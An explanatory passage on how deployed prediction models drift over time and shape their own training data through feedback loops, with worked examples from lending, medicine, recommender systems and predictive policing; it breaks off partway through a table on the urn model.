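Early studies made it look as if almost every model gets worse over time, partly because of how researchers chose the data. For *Wild-Time* (2022), Yao, Choi and colleagues trained models on the earlier years of five datasets, including news headlines and hospital records, and tested them on later years. Performance fell by an average of 20%, and none of the 13 training methods they tried closed the gap. They had deliberately chosen datasets on which performance fell substantially, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for a typical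 model.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated deployments of four types of model on 32 datasets from weather, air travel, finance and hospital operations. They chose data with no abrupt changes and found degradation, from mild decline to sudden failure, in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout, so how long a model lasts evidently depends on its type as well as on the data.

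One task in *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) was to classify the sex of students in US yearbook photographs taken from 1905 to 2013. The best image networks were right about 93% of the time on the period they had trained on but lost nearly 14 points on later years. The simplest network lost only 7 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best test score is often the least robust after deployment. But the best networks were still more accurate on later years, averaging about 79% against about 62% for the simplest, so a smaller drop does not by itself make a model the better choice. The size of the drop also depends on the task. When models sorted scientific papers by subject, most lost only about 3 points of AUC.

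Epic's sepsis model is a well-known case of disappointing performance after deployment, but the evidence for drift is weak, and the problem seems to have been there from the start. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018–2019, which found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The researchers used a different definition of sepsis and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened, which could explain the gap without any change over time. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later work, which found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. TechTarget reports on a review of outside tests of Epic's tools up to August 2025, which put the sepsis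 model's mean AUC at 0.65.

Several recent clinical studies found slow decay:

- **Intensive care.** In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 had an AUC of 0.85 on patients from 2018. Training on 2017 data raised this only to 0.88, and data from 2013 did slightly better still.
- **Self-harm.** *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* covers a system built on emergency-department notes from 2012–2017. It detected 79% of cases in its original test and 76% in 2018–2021.
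- **Deaths in hospital.** *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of 1.83 million Maryland discharge records, in which models remained effective for over a year before gradually declining.

A model's predicted probabilities can become less accurate while its AUC stays stable, because AUC measures only ranking. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), three credit models ranked later borrowers about as well as earlier ones, but their Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, worsened by nearly 0.05. As in the flu example, a change in the overall rate (here, of default) could produce this pattern. A lender could still use the ranking to choose its safest applicants, but it might misprice their loans. Similarly, in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative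 thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026), the AUC was still 0.88 among 152 later patients, but the model overestimated their risk on average.

Fraud detection decayed faster in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026). Over four successive periods, the original model's F1, a score that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that were correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The best retrained model fell from 0.30 to 0.22, so retraining improved performance but didn't stop the decline. Fraud also became rarer during the test, which tends to lower F1 even if a model still distinguishes fraud from honest payments equally well.

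Language models go out of date because their training text ends at a cutoff date. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models' recall of world events was stable for 2015–2022 and dropped for 2023–2025, in line with their cutoffs. In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), accuracy on questions from daily news declined steadily over time, and giving models retrieved articles reduced the problem but did not remove it. A developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide, since *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that stated and measured cutoffs can differ by months or years.

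The size of the decline also depends on the test. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions based on scientific papers. Accuracy fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions, but not on questions a language model had written from the same papers. Further training on newer text can help a little. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), it improved five of six small models on questions about events later than any of their training text. The average gain across all six was 0.028 in F1.

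### When only one group is affected

Most of these figures are averages over everyone in the test, and an average can hide a serious decline in a small group. Suppose a model errs on 10% of all cases, and its error rate then doubles to 20% for a group that makes up 5% of them:

total error = 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%

The total error rate has risen by only half a percentage point. If the error rate for everyone else fell slightly at the same time, to 9.47%, the total would not change.

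Overall accuracy can also hide a decline in how well a model detects rare outcomes. In *From data to decisions* (2026), a model that predicted deaths among burn patients was 93.1% accurate in its original test and 92.1% accurate on later patients, but the share of deaths it identified fell from 78.1% to 68.3%. The study was small, and the confidence interval for the later figure runs from 53% to 80%, so the fall could be due to chance.

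Davis and colleagues have much more data on differences between groups. They trained models on VA operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The pneumonia model was at first 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Its accuracy then declined for both groups, but faster for Black patients, which opened a growing gap. Performance on readmission also declined overall, but the racial gaps stayed stable.

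The researchers also tried updating the models whenever predicted risks no longer matched outcomes in the whole population. Updating made the pneumonia model more accurate for both racial groups but did not close the gap between them. After updating, the accuracy gap between women and men almost returned to its original size for readmission, shrank somewhat for death and did not change for pneumonia. Davis and colleagues call the work exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the individual trends are less certain than the general finding that updates can affect groups differently.

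The gap between two groups can narrow because a model has become less reliable for one of them. Without updates, the pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, which narrowed the gap. Updating the model helped men more and left a wider gap in later years. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so an update fitted to the whole population mostly reflects changes among men.

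## How a model's decisions shape its next training data

Retraining works best when new records show what the world is like now. But when an organisation acts on a model's predictions, its actions also affect the records that developers will use to retrain or evaluate the model. A lender that uses a model to choose borrowers learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. If doctors act on a model's warning, the patient may never develop the illness it predicted.

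### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the feedback loops they describe by what a decision changes. It also simulates each kind of loop in a recommender system with one item and 1,000 users in two groups.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
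|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who keeps using the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | One group shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The people themselves | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Interests polarised and the gap between groups grew |
| Feature | The recorded facts about people | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappeared |
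| ML (machine learning) model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer sees the skills only of people it hired | Predictions became accurate quickly for one group and much later for the other |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' true interest, on a scale of 0 to 1 |

The feature loop was beneficial in this simulation because each round of recommendations added accurate new information about users' interests. Pagan and colleagues also match the loops to Suresh and Guttag's sources of harm. Sampling and ML model loops affect representation bias, while feature and outcome loops affect measurement bias. Individual loops affect historical bias, since earlier decisions have changed the people themselves, even if the records describe them accurately.

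One organisation can set off several feedback loops at once. A lender that refuses an applicant doesn't learn whether they would have repaid, while charging a higher rate may affect whether a borrower repays. These two problems need different mathematical methods.

### When a decision hides the outcome

Labels are selective when outcomes are visible only for the cases a decision selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. Courts use risk scores to predict whether defendants would miss a hearing or commit another crime if released, but the records cannot show what detained defendants would have done. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

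Suppose 1,000 people with short credit histories apply for loans. Loan officers interview them all and lend to 200, of whom 180 repay. Of the 800 they refuse, 480 would have repaid, but nobody observes this. The recorded repayment rate is 90%, while the true rate for all 1,000 is 66%. If the lender replaces its officers with a model trained on these records that uses only credit histories, the model will predict a 90% chance of repayment for every applicant with a short history, and the lender will approve far too many.

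The lender's records show only that the true repayment rate is between 18%, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and 98%, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what such data can establish when the decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks, and gives only partial answers. To get a single figure, an analyst has to assume that, among applicants with the same recorded features, approval was unrelated to whether they would repay. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of approval.

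Selective labels also make some errors last longer than others. Suppose a lender approves any group whose estimated repayment rate is at least 80%. If it overestimates a group's rate, it makes loans, sees defaults and corrects the estimate. But if it wrongly estimates that the rate is below 80%, it stops lending to the group and gets no new repayment data to correct the mistake. A group with a true rate of 85% has an 18% chance of producing fewer than eight repayments in its first ten loans, in which case the lender would exclude it permanently.

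De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the decision-makers had no information beyond what was in the data. For example, if a lender refuses every applicant of some kind, the data has no repayment records to adjust for those applicants. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes, which helps only if the experts are consistently right.

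Lenders can also learn from differences between decision-makers. A lenient loan officer approves some applicants whom a strict one would refuse, so the lenient officer's files show how those people repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea but calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. At a minimum, the lender would want applicants to reach officers more or less at random.

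### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it was meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining on such data converges.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and z for a case with its features and outcome. Ordinary theory assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the model with parameters θ. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly that model predicts case z. Each round of retraining then fits a new model to the data that the last one produced:

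θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases from D(θ(current))

A model θ* is a stable point if retraining returns the same model:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases from D(θ*)

Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how much the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε × d. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's" distance, the least average movement of cases that would turn one into the other.
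- **Smoothness (β)** limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A high value means that the data single out one model clearly.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. Each round leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance to that point. With ε = 0.3 and β/γ = 2, that fraction is 0.6, so ten rounds leave less than 1% of the original distance. Roughly, retraining settles if people react weakly to the model and the fit to the data worsens quickly as the model moves away from the best one.

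Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In their simplest example with no stable point, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast could behave like this if every driver avoided the roads it predicted would be busy.

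The theorem is hard to apply directly because an organisation rarely knows how sensitive its data are to its own model. It also requires strong convexity, which neural networks generally lack. Retraining them may still settle in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Why a stable model can be wrong or unfair

A stable model is the best fit to data that it helped to produce, but this doesn't guarantee that it is right about the world. Suppose that in each of two groups of borrowers, 10% would default at the standard interest rate and 20% at a high rate. The lender charges the high rate to any group with a predicted default rate above 15%.

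Past lenders charged group A the standard rate and group B the high rate, so the recorded default rates are 10% for A and 20% for B. A model trained on these records predicts those figures. The lender then charges B the high rate again, 20% of B default again, and retraining leaves the predictions unchanged. The predictions are all accurate, but group B pays more and defaults more only because earlier lenders charged it more. The theorem's guarantee of a single stable point does not apply here because a small change in the prediction, from just below 15% to just above it, causes a large jump in defaults.

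A stable model can also be wrong about the quantity that matters. In the hypothetical city, 80% of recorded crimes come from district A. If police send 80% of patrols there and recorded crime rises and falls with patrols, next year's records will show 80% again, although half the crime is in B. (The urn model of predictive policing, which comes up in the next section, formalises a loop of this kind.)

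Nor does a stable model necessarily have the lowest error once people have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues call that error the performative risk, and use a biased coin to show the difference. Cases are of two types, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, so the model's own prediction pushes the types apart. The stable and the lowest-risk values of θ are:

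θ(stable) = μ / (1 − ε)

θ(lowest risk) = μ / (1 − 2ε)

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable value is about 0.14 and the lowest-risk value is 0.25. The lowest-risk model gives the first type a probability of 75%, although the true probability under that model is 67.5%. This exaggeration lowers risk because it makes outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. A lender that minimised performative risk could therefore benefit from making its risky borrowers riskier, so low error after deployment doesn't guarantee fairness either.

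Perdomo and colleagues prove that the gap between the two values is at most proportional to ε, so it is small when people react weakly. In general, though, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which that model is the only stable point.

### Recommender loops in simulations

A recommender system chooses which films, songs or products to show each user, and developers retrain it on users' clicks. An item that the system rarely shows gets few clicks, which the retrained system can wrongly treat as a lack of interest. Popular items already have many clicks, so the system may show them more often and make them even more popular.

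Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, express this growth in popularity bias with a formula:

rise in average popularity = K × d / (N + K)

When users accept recommendations and those interactions are added to the training data, the average popularity of items in the data rises by Kd/(N + K). Here N is the number of interactions already in the data, K is the number of accepted recommendations, and d is how much more popular the recommended items are than the items in the data. If N is 1,000, K is 250 and d is 20, average popularity rises by 4. It rises again after every retraining as long as d stays above zero, which is an assumption that does not follow from the formula.

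*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes an earlier simulation that examined whether such loops make users more alike. The researchers gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes so they could compare the users' choices with the ones that would have suited them best. They added ten new items in each round and averaged the results over ten runs.

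In one version of the simulation, the recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for 50 more. Users' choices became slightly too similar, but the effect soon faded. In the other version, the recommender first trained after 10 rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. Under every method except random and ideal recommendation, users' choices then grew more alike than their tastes justified, with no matching gain in how well the items suited them. The users whom the system served worst tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to another user's.

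Mansoury and colleagues started with 1,000,209 real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site. Women were 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. The researchers ran three algorithms through 20 rounds of recommending films, simulating users' choices and retraining. Under all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose. Women's recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did, and towards the tastes of the original population, whose ratings came mostly from men.

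These simulated users chose films by position in the recommendation list, and their profiles could grow only through recommendations. Real viewers can ignore a bad suggestion or search for something else. The simulation therefore shows how a feedback loop could disadvantage a minority, but it probably overstates the effect on a real service.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining for eight recommendation algorithms, with users choosing for themselves some of the time. They used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all purchases or listening. On the Amazon data, the coefficient for one algorithm,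 SpectralCF, rose from 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. On Last.fm the changes were mild, and an older method, ItemKNN, directed more listening to niche artists.

Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each user's consumption became less varied over time, however often users followed recommendations. This happened even when users never followed them, so recommendations cannot be the whole cause. The simulation assumed that when users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were either already popular or ones they had consumed before. That assumption probably explains much of the narrowing.

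### What field experiments found

Improving a recommender can make viewing less concentrated on hits, as an experiment at Netflix found. From February to April 2025, the company tested its recommender on 8.56 million subscribers. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement made over 60 days. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, measured concentration by adding up the squared shares of all titles. The improvements reduced concentration by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

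Moderately popular titles gained at the expense of the biggest hits, with little change for the most obscure. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, so subscribers were not simply turning away from unfamiliar suggestions. Netflix designed none of the changes to favour less popular titles. Aridor and colleagues think the shift happened because a better algorithm needs less data to predict who would like a lesser-known title, so it falls back on hits less often.

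The experiment provides less evidence about the loop itself, because it compared newer algorithms with older ones, and Netflix had developed both from viewing that its recommendations had already influenced. Sixty days may also be too short for slow effects to appear, and all the researchers worked for Netflix. A direct test would run two copies of the same algorithm, retraining one copy on ordinary viewing data and the other on data from randomised recommendations.

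A field experiment provides more direct evidence that a brief change in what people see can alter later recommendations. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps tried to reduce late-night use with clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app ranked these clips higher for each user in a randomly chosen group until that user had received one. About 18% of that group received a clip, compared with 2% of the control group.

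In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report that the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The effects lasted for weeks after it ended. They think the app had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, and so had little evidence of their interest. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the app began to recommend more celebrity content. If so, the app had the same problem as the lender, and the campaign was an accidental experiment that revealed the hidden outcomes. But the app randomised the clips, not the retraining, so it is hard to rule out that some viewers acquired a new taste for celebrities.

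### Medical predictions that cancel or fulfil themselves

A model's medical warning can look wrong because doctors acted on it and prevented the illness. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, and 40 of them would develop it without treatment. Doctors act on the warning and prevent 30 of those cases, so the records show only 10. The model now appears to have overstated the risk fourfold. If developers retrain it on these records, it will estimate the risk at 10%, and doctors who trust the new figure may stop the preventive treatment. Sepsis cases would then rise again.

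A loss of accuracy after deployment can therefore be a sign of success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that if a model's probabilities match outcomes both before and after deployment, using it has not changed those outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions. It also proves that a model can harm a group of patients and still distinguish well between those who do badly and those who do not, because the harm makes its predictions come true.

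*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts patients with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant below that cutoff. More of them may die without the machine, and their deaths appear to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save a quarter of such patients, the hospital's records will not show it, because none of them receives the treatment.

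Doctors faced this problem before they had AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect an extremely poor quality of life if he wakes, and they and his family decide to withdraw treatment. That may be reasonable, but it means that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

Estimates of how often this happens depend on the rare patients who stay on treatment despite a poor prognosis, and the evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who began with the lowest possible coma score had a favourable outcome six months later. It also mentions patients who recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation. By contrast, *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography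 recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports no unexpected late recovery among patients who stayed on treatment despite poor findings.

Timing may partly explain the difference. The second group's doctors combined several kinds of test and usually observed patients for at least seven days, while an initial coma score is a crude, early measure. Self-fulfilling errors are probably more common when doctors act on early predictions. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment.

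### When a model's output becomes training data

Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text, images or labels that another model produced. This can amplify a bias even if no one acts on a prediction. Language models often run at settings that favour likely words, so their output can exaggerate patterns in their training data. Suppose 60% of the sentences about nurses in a collection of human writing use "she", and each model squares the odds of "she" in its training data. A model trained on the human writing would use "she" in 69% of its sentences about nurses. A second model trained only on the first one's output would use it in 84%, and a third trained only on the second one's output would use it in 96%.

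Keeping human text in each new training set limits the effect. If half of each set is the original human text, the share of "she" in the training data levels off at 75%. Even a model that copies proportions accurately can lose rare items by chance. Something that appears on average once in 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences, and a model trained only on that sample has no example of it to learn from.

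### Exploration, hold-out groups and weighting

Exploration means sometimes overriding the model's decision to see what happens. The lender with 1,000 applicants could pick 50 at random from the 800 it refused and lend to them. If 30 repay, it can estimate that about 60% of the refused group would have repaid. If each repaid loan earns $500 and each default costs $2,000, those 50 loans lose the lender $25,000. Twenty people also default on loans they would not otherwise have had, which may damage their credit for years.

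The lender cannot simply add the new loans to its records. Of all 250 borrowers, 210 repaid, a rate of 84%, but the sample contains every applicant the officers liked and only one in 16 of the others. Weighting by the inverse of the chance of selection, as the clinic did with its pregnant patients, corrects this:

estimated repayments = 180 / 1 + 30 / (1/16) = 180 + 480 = 660

This recovers the true rate of 66%, but the estimate is less certain because each of the 50 random loans now represents 16 applicants. The standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, and it would be about 12 with only 10 random loans.

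When a recommender explores, the main loss is users' attention. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate from a model of viewers' choices that fully random recommendations would cut engagement on Netflix by 16%. A service can instead randomise a small share of what it shows, and may regain the attention it loses. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports that, in tests over three months on a very large short-video platform, exploration improved users' long-term experience by giving new and niche videos more exposure. In a preliminary test of weighting, Chaney and colleagues found that it could make recommendations both more useful and less likely to push users towards the same choices.

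A hold-out group is a set of people on whom the organisation does not use the model, or keeps using an old version, as Netflix did in its experiment. In the sepsis example, a hold-out group would show that 40% of flagged patients fall ill without early treatment, so the model was right. But for every 100 flagged patients in that group, 30 would develop sepsis that a warning could have prevented. Withholding the warnings would be hard to justify unless doctors were unsure whether they helped. A hospital that plans to introduce warnings gradually could randomise the order in which wards receive them, and use the wards still waiting as the comparison.

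A hold-out group of patients predicted to die would mean continuing their treatment whatever the prognosis, sometimes against their wishes or their family's. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning where possible from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This leaves less data to learn from, and those patients may be unusual in ways that affect their survival, such as being younger.

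These methods all require a record of what the model recommended and whether anyone followed it. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to log at least the recommender's details alongside users' behaviour. If an organisation keeps only the outcomes, analysts may later be unable to work out how likely each outcome was to be observed.

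## Why a predictive policing model keeps sending patrols to the same place

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime will occur in order to direct patrols. It can create a loop like the lender's, because patrols affect which crimes enter the records used for the next forecast. The strength of the loop depends on how police learn of crimes. Police observe discovered incidents themselves, such as a drug sale on a street corner, whereas they learn of reported incidents, such as most burglaries, from a victim or witness.

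### How PredPol scores a place

PredPol is a commercial forecasting system that police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used. Much of the research on feedback in policing uses it as the example, partly because its algorithm is public. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version they tested in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. It divides the area into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and calculates a crime rate for each:

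λₙ(t) = μₙ + sum over past incidents of θω × e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the predicted rate in box n at time t, and μₙ is a constant baseline for that box. The sum covers earlier incidents in the same box, at times tᵢ. Each incident immediately raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at rate ω. On average, each incident directly triggers θ more. The formula comes from seismology, where one earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Similarly, a burglary is often followed by others nearby.

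Suppose a box has a baseline of 0.02 incidents a day, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1. A burglary adds 0.03, raising the predicted rate to 0.05. The addition shrinks to 0.011 after 10 days and to 0.0015 after 30.

Every morning the software re-estimates μ, θ and ω from the previous 365 days of records. It estimates how likely each incident is to have been triggered by an earlier one, then uses those probabilities to update the parameters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. It then ranks the boxes, and officers receive a map of the top 20 for their shift.

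Both parts of the formula therefore depend only on recorded incidents. If each incident triggers θ others on average, the long-run predicted rate is μ / (1 − θ), which roughly matches the rate at which incidents are recorded. In the hypothetical city where police record 40 crimes in district A and 10 in district B, the model would predict about four times as much crime in A as in B, although the true number of crimes is the same in both.

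Earthquake forecasting doesn't have this problem. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites the explanation that seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Police cannot watch a whole city that way. The formula also has no term for where officers went. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that police can interrupt a series of crimes, which their model does not account for.

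### What the algorithm did with Oakland's drug records

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac tested what the algorithm would do with uneven records by applying it to drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because they could estimate its location without police data. A sample of people report whether they use drugs in the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, so it includes use that police never learn about. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) explains how the researchers combined the survey's 2011 results with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that resembles the city's real one, to estimate the number of drug users in every box.

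The estimate suggested that drug users lived throughout the city, in numbers that varied mainly with population density. But the drug crimes police recorded were clustered around West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes.

For each day of the simulation, the algorithm used the previous six months of records to choose boxes for extra patrols. It mostly chose places that already had many records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, and residents of other races at about 1.5 times the White rate. Lum's summary, HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), concludes that patrols would have gone almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. (HRDAG is the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked.)

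This first simulation had no feedback loop. Isaac and Lum left the real records unaltered, as if the extra patrols had discovered nothing new, so the simulation shows only that the algorithm reproduces a pattern already in its data. In a second version, they gave targeted boxes a 20% chance each day of producing additional discovered crimes. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in those boxes. This result follows fairly directly from the assumption, and it shows how a loop would affect PredPol's forecasts, but not how many extra crimes real patrols discover.

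Critics objected that PredPol was not used to forecast drug crime. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the researchers' argument applies to any model trained on unrepresentative records. Isaac also cites emails from 2012–2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict. Even so, drug crime is unusually prone to a feedback loop because it rarely has a victim who calls the police. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) says that most such systems use crimes reported by the public.

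Another objection is that people don't always use drugs where they live. About 65% of the Oakland records concerned possession, and the researchers cite evidence that most drug use happens indoors, in private homes or at social events. Their estimate is plausible for drug use, but it probably makes dealing look more evenly spread than it is. The loop in the second simulation doesn't depend on this estimate, because it appears whenever extra patrols add extra records.

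### The loop as an urn of coloured balls

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simpler model to work out where such a loop ends. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, with one colour for each area. Every day has three steps:

1. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. The officer patrols the area with that colour.
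2. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The proportion of A-balls, x, is both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there next.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 8 A-balls and 2 B-balls. The next ball added will be an A-ball with probability 0.8, which would raise A's share to 9/11, or 81.8%. Otherwise it will be a B-ball, and A's share will fall to 8/11, or 72.7%. The expected share is therefore unchanged:

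0.8 × 81.8% + 0.2 × 72.7% = 80%

The same is true at every later step. If a of the n balls are A-balls, the expected share after the next addition is (a + a/n) / (n + 1), which simplifies to a/n. New records therefore do not, on average, move the estimate towards the correct 50%. As the urn fills, the most a single ball can change the share shrinks, and the share eventually settles.

A's share of patrols settles at a random value drawn from the Beta(8, 2) distribution, whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.12. A has a 23% chance of ending up with more than 90% of patrols and a 2% chance of ending up with less than half. The crime rate affects how quickly the urn fills, but not where the share settles.

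A longer history with the same bias makes the outcome more predictable but no more accurate. With 800 A-balls and 200 B-balls at the start, the final share of A-balls has a standard deviation of only 0.013, so it will almost certainly be close to 80%. If an officer chose an area by tossing a fair coin each day, the records would approach an even split.

### When one area has slightly more crime

Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The expected share of new balls that are A-balls is:

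A's share of new balls = 0.10x / [0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)]

When x is 50%, 47.6% of new balls are A-balls, and when x is 80%, 78.4% are. As long as both colours are present, the proportion of A-balls is smaller among new balls than in the urn, so A's share tends to fall. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by the mathematician Henrik Renlund to prove that A's share eventually reaches zero, whatever the starting numbers. All patrols end up in B, although A has 47.6% of the crime.

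The theorem gives the outcome after unlimited time, and the urn can take extremely long to get close to it. Ignoring chance, the number of B-balls grows in proportion to the number of A-balls raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two crime rates. Starting from 8 A-balls and 2 B-balls, the urn would need about 17 million recorded crimes before B caught up with A. With rates this close, the starting records would determine patrols for any realistic period. A larger difference in crime rates speeds up the process, as does discarding old records.

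Whether it is a mistake to send every patrol to B depends on what the police want to achieve. Ensign and colleagues assume that an area's share of patrols should equal its share of crime. A force that only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible would patrol B every day and discover 11 crimes per 100 days, compared with about 10.5 under proportional patrols. But A would then have no patrols because of a one-point difference in crime. If crime in A later doubled, nobody would be there to discover it, so the urn would not reflect the increase.

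### Adding crimes that residents report

Most police files also contain reported incidents, which can come from either area wherever the officer is. Suppose the crime rates are 0.6 a day in A and 0.4 in B. Both discovered and reported incidents occur at these rates, and each kind has a weight of 0.5. The expected additions to the urn are then:

| Area patrolled | A-balls added | B-balls added |
|---|---|---|
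| A | 0.3 discovered + 0.3 reported = 0.6 | 0.2 reported |
| B | 0.3 reported | 0.2 discovered + 0.2 reported = 0.4 |

If the officer goes to A with probability x, the average number of A-balls added each day is 0.6x + 0.3(1 − x), or 0.3 + 0.3x. The average number of balls of either colour is 0.8x + 0.7(1 − x), or 0.7 + 0.1x. The urn settles when A's share of new balls equals its share of the balls already there:

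x = (0.3 + 0.3x) / (0.7 + 0.1x)

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives:

x² + 4x − 3 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is √7 − 2, or 64.6%. The correct share is 60%, so the loop still favours A, but by far less than it would without reports. (The general formula that Ensign and colleagues print selects the correct root only when B has more crime. Here it would give A a negative share.)

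The size of the error depends heavily on the weight of discovered incidents. Repeating the calculation with other weights gives these results:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols sent to A (correct share: 60%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% |
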